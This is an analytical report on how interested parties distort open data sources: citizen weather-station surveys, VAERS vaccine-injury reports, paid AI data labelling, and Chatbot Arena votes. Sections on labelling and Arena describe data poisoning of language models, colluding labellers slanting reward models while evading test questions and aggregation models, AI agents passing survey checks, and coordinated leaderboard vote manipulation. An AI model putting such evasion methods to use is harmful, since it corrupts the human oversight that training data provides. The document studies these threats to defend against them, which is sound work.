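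## Citizen science and public reporting systems

The RubyGems dispute was about server access and the right to publish code. People can influence a body that collects data from the public without gaining such powers, because its results depend on what people choose to send in. This is true of citizen science, in which laypeople work with professional scientists on research, and of public reporting systems, such as the one the United States uses to watch for side effects of vaccines.

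In the most familiar kind of citizen science, volunteers record observations for a study scientists designed. *A framework for addressing ethical issues in citizen science* (Resnik, Elliott and Miller, 2015) reports that birdwatchers sent Britain's Garden BirdWatch 100 million observations in 20 years. Residents may also help plan a study of their own neighbourhood, and campaign groups pay scientists to study questions the groups have chosen.

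An organized interest can distort such data by influencing who reports, what they report and who interprets the results. People with a grievance have more reason to report than people without one, and they may also choose where to measure. In a 2014 study of air near gas wells, most sampling sites were places where residents already had headaches or other symptoms. Samples like these can show that some sites are polluted, but not how common the pollution is. Even accurate data can mislead if the person interpreting them has a stake in the answer.

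Scientists routinely check volunteers' data for mistakes. Resnik and colleagues describe how biologists at Project FeederWatch, a North American bird survey, questioned 378 of the 1.3 million observations they received in 2008–2009, or about 0.03%. They got 291 replies, of which 158 confirmed the observation, 45 led to a correction and 88 offered too little evidence. This method catches reports that look odd, but it would probably miss many believable reports that all lean the same way.

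### A survey of weather stations

In 2007 Anthony Watts, a critic of mainstream climate science, started surfacestations.org to inspect the stations behind the official US temperature record. More than 650 volunteers photographed stations and noted what stood near the thermometers. The project rated each station from 1 to 5, using criteria that NOAA, the US weather and climate agency, had adopted for a newer network. Stations rated 1 or 2 were well away from artificial heat, while those rated 5 were right beside or above a source such as a building or car park. By February 2010 the project had usable surveys of 1,007 stations, 82.5% of the network, and only 80 of those stations rated 1 or 2.

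The volunteers had found a real problem, although their criteria were stricter than the ones NOAA had used when it set up those stations. Watts went further in a 2009 report for the Heartland Institute, a think tank, arguing that the record of the previous 30 years or so was probably biased towards warming. Photographs alone can't establish this, because a thermometer next to a car park doesn't affect the trend if it reads too high by the same amount every year.

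NOAA scientists Menne, Williams and Palecki tested the idea with the project's own ratings in *On the reliability of the U.S. surface temperature record* (2010). Using the ratings that were public in mid-2009, which covered about 40% of the network, they compared 71 well-sited stations (rated 1 or 2) with 454 poorly sited ones (rated 3 to 5).

| Warming since 1980, °C per decade | Well-sited stations | Poorly sited stations |
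|---|---|---|
| Daily highs, uncorrected | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Daily lows, uncorrected | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Daily highs, corrected | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Daily lows, corrected | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Before corrections, daily highs had risen only half as fast at the poorly sited stations as at the well-sited ones, the opposite of what Watts expected. The likely reason is a change of instruments. From the mid-1980s, NOAA replaced many glass thermometers with electronic ones, which often ended up closer to buildings because they needed a cable to an indoor display. But the electronic thermometers recorded lower highs than the glass ones. About 75% of the poorly sited stations had electronic thermometers, compared with 30% of the well-sited ones.

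NOAA corrects the record for changes in the time of day when observers take readings, and for sudden shifts at one station that its neighbours don't share. After both corrections, the well-sited and poorly sited stations had nearly the same trend. Comparing neighbours could spread errors from bad stations to good ones, but Menne and colleagues reported that this step had barely changed the well-sited stations' figures. Most of the correction to those stations was for time of day, which doesn't involve neighbours.

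Watts and six other researchers then repeated the test with the full survey in *Analysis of the impacts of station exposure* (Fall et al., 2011). The repeat was warranted because about a third of the stations that the early list rated as good turned out to be poorly sited, and the first volunteers had gone to the stations that were easiest to reach, which tended to be near cities. For the final survey, the project resurveyed any station on which the two reviewers and the volunteer did not all agree.

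The new test produced the same result for average temperature. Between 1979 and 2008, the corrected trend was about 0.32°C per decade for stations of every rating. Even without the comparison of neighbouring stations, the trend for the whole network was within 0.01°C per decade of the trend at the best sites. Watts, who had led the survey's quality control, co-authored the paper, which found no sign in average temperature of the bias he had proposed.

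But the survey also showed that at poorly sited stations the recorded lows had risen too fast and the highs too slowly, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Menne and colleagues had seen only a slight difference in the uncorrected lows, perhaps because they grouped the few worst stations with many mediocre ones. From 1895 to 2009, the uncorrected average trend was about twice as large at the worst sites as at the best. The corrections removed nearly all of that gap, so conclusions about the long record depend on corrections that critics distrust.

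Measurements from outside the network can help check its data, just as questions with known answers help check paid labellers' work. NOAA's newer Climate Reference Network has three thermometers at each station and strict siting rules. Menne and colleagues compared its monthly figures for 2004–2008 with the corrected record and found a squared correlation of 0.998 for highs and 0.996 for lows, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

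Five years is too short to test a long trend. *An Intercomparison of Temperature Trends in the U.S. Historical Climatology Network* (Vose, Applequist and colleagues, 2012) compared the corrected station record for 1979–2008 with six reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a computer model. The station record showed warming of 0.327°C per decade, and the reanalyses averaged 0.342°C. If bad siting had inflated the station record, it should have shown more warming than the reanalyses, but it showed slightly less.

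Outsiders could check this partisan project because the volunteers at surfacestations.org supplied only the station ratings. The temperatures came from NOAA, and the project could not change them. Outsiders could also compare the ratings with independent assessments by National Weather Service staff. When Menne and colleagues used only the stations on which the volunteers and the staff agreed, the corrected trends hardly changed.

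### Lawsuits and vaccine reports

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) has no comparable separation, because the people who report injuries also supply the data that others count. According to KFF's *How Does the Federal Government Monitor Vaccine Safety?*, VAERS dates from 1990 and grew out of a 1986 law that Congress passed after a wave of lawsuits against vaccine makers. Anyone can submit a report, whether or not a vaccine caused the problem.

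CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* lists among the system's uses detecting new, unusual or rare problems. Clinical trials are often too small to find these. Open reporting helps with this because a strict entry test might exclude the first few reports of a real side effect. But VAERS doesn't record how many vaccinated people had no problem, so the reports alone can't show how often a problem occurs or what caused it.

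Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, examined how lawsuits had affected reports to the system. They downloaded the public files in July 2004, searched them for words that suggested litigation, and reviewed the cases involving the most common symptoms. Most of the recent reports about thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury, were connected with litigation, as were many about autism.

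Orac (2006) gives the paper's figures in *How vaccine litigation distorts the VAERS database*. Orac is the pen name of David Gorski, a surgeon and outspoken critic of anti-vaccine claims. Excluding reports about Lyme disease, litigation-related reports rose from 7 in 2000 to 213 in 2002. The share of autism reports connected with litigation rose from zero in 1999 to 35% in 2002. For thimerosal reports, excluding allergic reactions, the share rose from zero in 2000 to 87% in 2002.

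Shares this large can create a trend by themselves. If the number of other thimerosal reports had stayed level, the litigation-related ones would have made the total almost eight times as large within two years. Under the same assumption, the total number of autism reports would have grown by about half. A researcher who counted reports per year could have mistaken either rise for a growing danger from vaccines.

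Some researchers did use the counts this way. Orac describes how Mark and David Geier, a father and son, published studies based on VAERS that people suing over vaccines then cited as evidence. Reports prompted by lawsuits therefore became part of the data in studies used to support lawsuits.

This does not show that the reports were false or that anyone filed them to change the totals. A lawyer may simply have wanted a client's complaint on record. Publicity alone can have a similar effect. About 75% of the autism reports from 1990 to 2001 arrived after Andrew Wakefield's since-discredited study linked autism to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

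The word search probably missed some cases, since Goodman and Nordin found no way to identify every report that came through the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. They asked researchers who use VAERS to state which reports they include and exclude, and they offered to share their own code. This defence is easy to adopt because it leaves the system open to everyone, and it lets analysts compare the trend with and without the litigation-related reports.

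Federal agencies mainly deal with the problem by treating VAERS as a source of warnings that need further study. They can do that study with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which CDC also set up in 1990, using medical records from health-care organizations. These records include vaccinated people who stayed healthy, so researchers can compare rates. Lawsuits might still affect who seeks a diagnosis, but a surge of reports to VAERS does not change the medical records.

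Staff also follow up on some reports. According to Orac, a doctor named James Laidler once reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, but someone noticed it, contacted him and asked for permission to delete it. As with the bird survey, this check works best on obviously false reports.

### New incentives to report

The US government is now changing how it gathers these reports and how the public sees them. In October 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, launched a campaign to document health problems after vaccination. According to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026), the campaign includes a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS. The department will also require electronic health records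 to capture such problems.

STAT's *RFK Jr. plans changes to vaccine injury reporting system* calls the idea of improving the system uncontroversial, although researchers told STAT that Kennedy had exaggerated how many side effects go unrecorded. Doctors who have examined a patient may also send better reports than strangers do. But payment would probably increase the number of reports even if vaccines caused no more injuries than before. Anyone comparing years would have to account for when payments began, just as Goodman and Nordin accounted for lawsuits.

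The reports have also become easier to search. The Food and Drug Administration has launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* describes as a replacement for VAERS and two other databases. The public can see new reports almost immediately. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* warns that search results leave out much of each case's story and outcome, so users may draw the wrong conclusions. An older search tool, CDC Wonder, has more detail and now includes follow-up reports, but it is harder to use.

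Control over how the reports are interpreted may matter more than any change to the reports themselves. In his first year Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises CDC on vaccines and chose replacements, many of whom shared his views, Aboulenein reports. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction after finding that he and his department had broken the law in reshaping the committee, which has been unable to meet to make recommendations since. The secretary appoints the committee's members, so it is not an open body, but the case shows that an official who cannot change the reports may still choose who interprets them.

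Peter Marks, formerly the FDA's top vaccine regulator, says he lost his job partly because he tried to prevent Kennedy from having unrestricted access to VAERS. He says he offered to make the system more transparent as a compromise, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. This is Marks's side of the dispute, and it doesn't show that anyone altered a report.

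### What volunteers should disclose

Surfacestations.org and the large number of litigation-related reports to VAERS both show that interested parties can shape data, or the public's reading of it, without capturing the body that collects it. Watts founded the weather-station survey, so there was no independent body for him to take over, and people suing over vaccines never gained control of VAERS. Rules about votes and offices offer little protection against this kind of influence, so much of the ethics literature concentrates on the interests of participants.

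Resnik and colleagues want volunteers to disclose their political and personal interests, as well as financial ones, to the scientists they work with. A project with thousands of volunteers can hardly publish a disclosure statement for each, so they suggest a summary. For example, a project that measures water quality near gas wells could say that several hundred of its volunteers strongly oppose the drilling. They also recommend publishing the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The Embassy of Good Science's *Conflicts of interest in citizen science* has since adopted both suggestions.

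Readers learn from a summary that the data may be biased, but not which measurements to doubt. The summary would be more useful if the project also compared opponents' readings with other people's at the same sites. Disclosure also depends on honesty, and a company could hide behind a front group that looks like a grassroots campaign, a tactic Resnik and colleagues also discuss.

They consider excluding people with the strongest conflicts of interest, such as anyone suing a company over the pollution under study, but prefer to decide case by case. A general ban could hurt poor communities that collect data because nobody else will. In Woburn, Massachusetts, 235 trained volunteers interviewed residents for a Harvard study, which in 1984 found an association between childhood leukaemia and two polluted wells. Critics objected that the volunteers had political goals, and several affected families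 were already suing the companies they blamed. The researchers kept the volunteers' 5,010 interviews and tested them for interviewer bias.

A ban would make even less sense for VAERS, since someone with a real vaccine injury has good reason to seek compensation. It would be better to ask people who file reports whether they have a claim pending. Analysts could then separate those reports without searching for words like "attorney".

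## Paid crowds that label data for AI

Most people who label data for AI do it for the pay, unlike people who report vaccine injuries or inspect weather stations, who usually care about the subject. Many labellers don't know whose model they are training, but developers still rely on them to tell good answers from bad ones. A labelling company that accepts nearly anyone who signs up online is therefore running an open oversight body, even though its members never vote.

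### From job advert to trained model

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a writer called Katya who had lost her marketing work to AI. A job advert led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data. An AI system interviewed her about her CV, and the job offer required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

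Katya joined several hundred people who were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". The project ended within days, and Mercor then offered her work rating real conversations on the chatbot's tone and how well it followed instructions.

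Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

A developer can train a model to imitate the ideal answers directly. To use preference data, the developer first trains a second model, called a reward model, on many of the labellers' choices so that it can score any answer. In the usual method, the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores.

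The reward model scores answers that no person has seen, so labellers' habits affect far more than the items they labelled. Isolated mistakes mostly cancel out, but the chatbot can learn a slant that many labellers share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of corrupted documents needed to affect a model stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow, so a very small share of a large dataset can be enough. Buyers of labels therefore need to look for small groups whose answers match unusually often, as well as checking average quality.

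### Cheating for pay

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people do small online tasks for small payments, and researchers use it for surveys as well as labelling. In summer 2018 several researchers noticed a sudden rise in poor answers, many from people abroad who had hidden their location to take surveys meant for the United States. One team then rechecked 37 of its own surveys, with 24,610 respondents, and found that about 20% of respondents in summer and autumn 2018 had hidden their location or were outside the country. The figure had already been over 15% in April 2015.

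In one survey from August 2018, 23.9% of respondents who hid their location failed at least one quality check, compared with 2.8% of those with no sign of fraud. Leaving the suspect answers in made the effects in an experiment look about 13% smaller. *Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys* attributes poor-quality responses partly to "click farms", where people complete surveys indiscriminately to earn money, and to software that does the same.

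Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, had similar trouble with a programme meant to use experts to train Google's AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine. According to internal documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot text between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees that clients required, and that the team assigning contributors had once sent over 800 spammers. Some remedies were crude, such as memos excluding people from whole countries, including Egypt and Kenya.

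Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. The former workers Landymore quotes describe people who wanted easy money, and none mentions an attempt to influence Google's models.

Labelling companies also pay more in rich countries, which has created a trade in accounts. For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch reporters posed as a Spaniard and a Romanian in online groups where people buy and sell access to labelling work. Some account owners in Europe and North America pass the work to someone in a poorer country and keep part of the pay. One Kenyan worker's account owner kept half. One reporter paid $100 for an account and never received it. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier, a platform owned by Scale, had blocked 40 of his accounts.

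Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real or fake accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. Here too the motive was money, since buyers wanted higher wages and sellers wanted a fee or a share.

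### How many answers come from AI

A worker can also save effort by letting a chatbot answer. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarize 16 medical abstracts, and estimated from their keystrokes and the text that AI had helped with 33–46% of the summaries. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut AI use by about half. But workers asked not to use AI included fewer of the essential keywords in their summaries.

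More recent estimates range from almost zero to more than 80%, partly because they count different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues want researchers to distinguish people who get help from AI from AI agents that complete surveys alone (*Reply to Westwood*, 2026). They were replying to Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had built an AI respondent that could pass standard quality checks and called the threat to online surveys "potentially existential" (DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

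In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for people who got help. In mid-2025 they gave the same five-minute survey to 50 people on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 49 on Mechanical Turk. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for agents among 5,200 respondents on 10 platforms, and *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* looked for them on seven.

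| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who seem to have used AI to write answers, or said they did | 84% on Mechanical Turk, 8% on Prolific |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Surveys that software seems to have completed | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Participants who failed tests for AI agents | 6–41%, depending on the platform |

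The first two results are compatible, since a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer is not an agent. The third is harder to reconcile with the second. Some of the failures were false alarms, because 2.4% of the people the researchers tested in person also failed. If people online failed at the same rate and the tests caught every agent, the true share of agents would range from about 4% to 40%. Paid participants at home may well be less attentive than people in a room with a researcher, which would lower these estimates further, but probably not to 1%.

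Outsiders can't fully check either side of this argument. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the 5,200-person study and built its detection tool. In a trial, the tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that Prolific has not let other researchers examine the tool. Rothschild and colleagues, one of whom works for Prolific, object that Westwood has withheld the code for the AI respondent.

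The motive in all these cases is again money. Someone who takes Xu and Malkin's survey about drones gains nothing from its results.

Most of this evidence concerns surveys, because labelling companies publish little. The problems probably carry over to labelling, at least where the same platforms supply workers for both. Expert projects with background checks and monitoring software may do better, though the Scale programme was also meant for experts.

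### No documented capture

None of these investigations documents an organized interest capturing a labelling pool. Financial motives are enough to explain every failure they describe. The closest thing to a sign of coordination is that 40.8% of Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk participants, about 20 people, had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. A group working together for the payments would explain that.

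But hardly anyone was looking for attempts at influence, which would be harder to spot than cheating for money. People who cheat for money tend to submit gibberish, duplicated text or work done too fast, which buyers have reason to reject. A labeller who wanted to tilt a model's answers on one subject would do careful work on everything else. In the account trade, some people already control dozens of accounts that look like separate workers. These accounts are sockpuppets even if the person running them only wants the wages, and an organized interest could hire that person.

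### Letting chance assign the work

Random assignment limits what a colluding group can do. Suppose a computer draws five labellers at random from a large pool to judge each item, and the majority decides. The group controls an item only if it gets at least three of the five places. If it makes up 10% of the pool, its chance of getting exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, where the 10 is the number of ways to choose three places out of five. Including the chances of getting four or five places brings the total to about 0.86%.

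| Colluding share of the pool | Items the group controls | Evenly disputed items that go its way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 59% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 68% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 84% |

If labellers choose their own items, three accounts are enough to control an item, however large the pool is. The Swedish companies that joined a standards committee for a single vote could likewise choose which decision to vote on. Whether participants choose their items or are assigned them also matters for public votes that rank AI models and for how X samples the raters of Community Notes.

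Random assignment protects less well against collusion when the choice between two answers is close, as the last column of the table shows. That column assumes that each honest labeller is equally likely to pick either answer, so a colluding group needs only a little honest support to win. A group with 10% of the pool would move the result on such items by nine percentage points. Preference data probably contains many close choices, since developers learn little from comparing a good answer with a terrible one.

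Assigning more labellers to each item helps against small groups of colluders. With nine labellers per item instead of five, a group making up 10% of the pool would control about 0.09% of items instead of 0.86%, but the work would cost 80% more. A group making up 40% would still control 26.7% of items. If colluders make up more than half the pool, extra labellers increase their control.

The calculation also counts accounts rather than people, so one person with 40 accounts in a pool of 400 would have the 10% share, and more if those accounts did more than their share of the work. Expert projects have a related weakness because their pools are small. A group needs 2,000 accounts to make up 20% of a pool of 10,000, but only three to make up 20% of a pool of 15 specialist lawyers. Chance offers little protection if an organized interest employs most of the people who are qualified to judge.

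### Test questions and track records

Labelling companies can mix in test questions whose answers they already know, and drop people who get too many wrong. This works well against random answers, because someone guessing between two options has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten out of ten right.

Test questions work less well against someone who gives false answers only occasionally. A labeller who falsifies 5% of answers has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 test questions, but so does an honest labeller who makes mistakes 5% of the time. A labeller who falsifies answers on only one subject will pass unless the test covers that subject. Many preference questions have no known answer, which is why developers ask people, so test questions can cover only the clear cases, such as an answer with an obvious factual error.

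AI can also answer many test questions, but people who rely on it still fail some of them. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph. Three leading chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of the others. The suspected users may have clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves and used a chatbot only for the written answers.

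Open questions were more revealing. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Such patterns may not last, because a new model can produce different answers.

A good track record used to be a reasonable substitute for testing. On Mechanical Turk, the people who post tasks approve or reject the results, and researchers often admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* found that this filter now produces practically no better data than admitting everyone, possibly because so few people reject work that nearly all workers meet the threshold. Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98% and still suspected 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using AI. Such a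 record takes too little effort to prove much, as with the code changes that an AI agent got accepted within two weeks.

Checks on behaviour do somewhat better. Xu and Malkin mainly flagged people who had copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. Together with participants' own admissions, these flags covered every response they suspected after reading all the data by hand. But they had no proof of who had used AI, and the check could wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in another program. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk backfired, as 29.4% of participants gave one-word or irrelevant answers. On Prolific, none of the 50 people asked to avoid AI seemed to use it, while four of the 50 who were not asked did, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence.

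Buyers can also pay for a better pool of participants. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found that panels which recruit their own participants gave better data, at a lower cost per usable response, than marketplaces that draw on many suppliers. Prolific runs such a panel and paid for the study, so someone else should repeat the comparison. The reasoning is plausible, because Rothschild and colleagues describe how such platforms follow the same people over time and look for anomalies across many surveys, which a client who sees only one batch of labels can't do.

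### When wrong answers agree

Statistical models can estimate how reliable labellers are without known answers. The best-known one, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts by treating the majority answer to each item as correct. It estimates how often each labeller is wrong, gives more weight to those who are wrong less often, works out the answers again with the new weights, and repeats these steps until the results settle. In a simple version for two-option questions, a labeller who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one labeller of the first kind can outvote five of the second.

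The method relies on labellers making their mistakes independently, so that two people who agree are probably both right. Coordination breaks that assumption. If three colluding accounts choose the same items, and two honest labellers also label each one, the colluders always form the majority. The model then estimates their error rate as zero and gives the honest labellers less weight each time they disagree with them.

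Random assignment makes this failure much less likely. If colluders make up 10% of the pool, each will share an item with at least two others only about 5% of the time. On most other items, honest labellers outnumber them and their false answers count against them. The two defences therefore work better together, although a group that lies only on disputed items would still be hard to distinguish from people with an unusual opinion.

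Labellers can also make the same mistakes without conspiring, for example by consulting the same chatbot. Some companies create this risk themselves by showing labellers an AI's suggestion to approve or correct. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this practice with 410 people and more than 7,000 labels on subjective questions. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels towards the AI's, but did not speed up their work. Models also scored much better when the researchers graded them against these labels than against labels people had chosen unaided. A company that buys human labels to check its model could therefore get labels that repeat the model's own answers.

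*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reward workers only for what they add to an AI's answers. The company has an AI answer the questions, then groups the questions by the AI's answer. Within each group, it checks whether two workers' answers match more often on the same question than on different ones.

For example, suppose careful workers would agree with the AI on 60% of the comments it labelled offensive. If two careful workers always reach the same conclusion, their labels match 100% of the time on the same comment but only 52% of the time on two different comments (0.6² + 0.4²), so each scores 48 points (100 − 52). A worker who copies the AI labels all of these comments offensive. That matches a careful worker's label 60% of the time whether or not they are labelling the same comment, so the copier scores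 zero.

Zhang and colleagues checked their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five types of AI model, and then simulated workers who cheated. Of the methods they compared, theirs held up best when workers copied an AI or answered at random on some questions. It works less reliably if the company's AI differs from the one the workers used. They think a company may need to check many answers against known ones to guard against workers who first work out the honest answer and then decide when to depart from it.

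The method is therefore better at catching people who want to be paid without doing the work than at catching people who want influence. If a group agreed on a political line, its members' answers would match in ways the AI's answers don't explain. The method would probably count that agreement as real human effort and score the group highly.

### Rules that don't reward exaggeration

Another approach is to combine preferences so that nobody gains by misstating them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by reporting false preferences, whatever the other labellers submit. A looser version allows gains up to a small, fixed limit.

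Whether a labeller can gain by exaggerating depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose five labellers rate how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Both the average and the median (the middle answer) are 5. If the labeller who wants 8 says 10 instead, the average rises to 5.4, which is closer to 8. The median stays at 5, and that labeller could change it only by answering below 5, which would lower it, away from 8.

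A chatbot's behaviour varies in many ways rather than one, so rules for real training are harder to design. The definition in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also covers only labellers who answer throughout as if they had different preferences, and leaves out those who flip particular answers after seeing them.

The paper also assumes that the labellers represent the people whose preferences the model should follow. Packing breaks that assumption even if nobody lies. If two more people who sincerely want a 10 join the five in the example, the median rises from 5 to 6. Two sockpuppets asking for a 10 would raise it by the same amount.

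## Chatbot Arena and public votes on AI models

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, and was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Anyone can vote and voters are unpaid, whereas labelling companies choose whom to hire. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI lab uses the ranking. The companies that Arena ranks have the most to gain from influencing it.

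### From votes to scores

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the original procedure. A visitor types a question and sees answers from two unnamed models, A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Because the site picks the two models, a company's fans can't select its latest model and vote for it. The assignment is only partly random, since visitors still choose the questions.

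A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

Suppose A wins 60 of its 90 votes against B, and B wins 60 of its 90 against C. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal two thirds. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, or 4/(4 + 1), even if the site has never paired them. For hundreds of models, software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. It then converts those strengths to a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

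### Making false votes expensive

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that a fairly small number of coordinated votes could change a model's rank on Chatbot Arena if the site had no defences. They told the site's operators in August 2024 and worked with them on protections before publishing. At that point the operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the rankings this way.

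The researchers judged most defences by how much they would add to an attacker's costs. An attacker would pay once for preparation, and also for accounts and for each question or vote. Without defences, an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for preparation.

| Defence | Effect on an attacker | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Login through an email, phone or social media account | Each extra account costs money | People may use the site differently if they aren't anonymous |
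| Limit on activity per account | The attacker needs more accounts | A low limit also stops keen honest users |
| CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from software) for each vote | A small fee per vote | Extra work for every voter |
| Discounting questions that someone has asked before | About $2.20 per action | Honest people repeat questions too |

At $2.20 each, 10,000 actions would cost $22,000. That would probably deter a hobbyist but not a large company. Huang and colleagues concede that it is almost impossible to stop an attacker with enough money.

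The site can also compare each user's votes with what ordinary users would choose. Huang and colleagues flagged voters if ordinary users would produce such unusual patterns by chance less than 1% of the time, so the test would also flag about one honest user in 100. In their simulations, the test caught careless attackers but not those who imitated ordinary voters. Adding random noise to the published scores made imitators easier to detect but made the public ranking less accurate.

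Arena already had some defences before the study, including bot protection and activity limits, and its operators were adding login and more CAPTCHAs when the study came out. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal patterns in September 2025. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently and fixed other faults in its data. The rankings barely changed, either because there were few bad votes or because the filters missed the carefully disguised ones.

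### Private tests before release

A company can also improve its rank without false votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the ranking from January 2024 to April 2025, using several data sources that covered 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers. The lead authors and several others worked for Cohere, whose models the site ranks. They disclose this and say they began investigating after a Cohere model seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

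Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Developers could enter unreleased models under codenames, see how voters rated them, and release only the version the developers preferred. In data from January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from universities. Meta had another 16 in the separate ranking for models that interpret images. The researchers had to infer who owned each model, using a method they call approximate. But private testing was common, since Arena itself reported more than 300 such tests by late April 2025, alongside more than 400 public models.

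Testing many versions helps partly because a score from a limited number of votes reflects luck as well as quality. The best of several scores will on average be higher than a single score, even if all the versions are equally good. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

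They also simulated the effect of testing more versions but report it inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the detailed account gives about 50 points from 20.

### Unequal exposure

The site also showed some developers' models far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons on its busiest day, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Over the whole period, OpenAI's models received about 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, together received 29.7%.

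A developer whose models appear more often on Chatbot Arena gets more of the public's questions to learn from, and many questions recur. For example, 7.3% of the questions Cohere received through the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. Another AI judged each version against a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The researchers also gave the three versions MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

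| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Meta's model on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, but the models' general knowledge did not improve. So they had probably learned to handle the kind of question asked on the site rather than become more capable overall.

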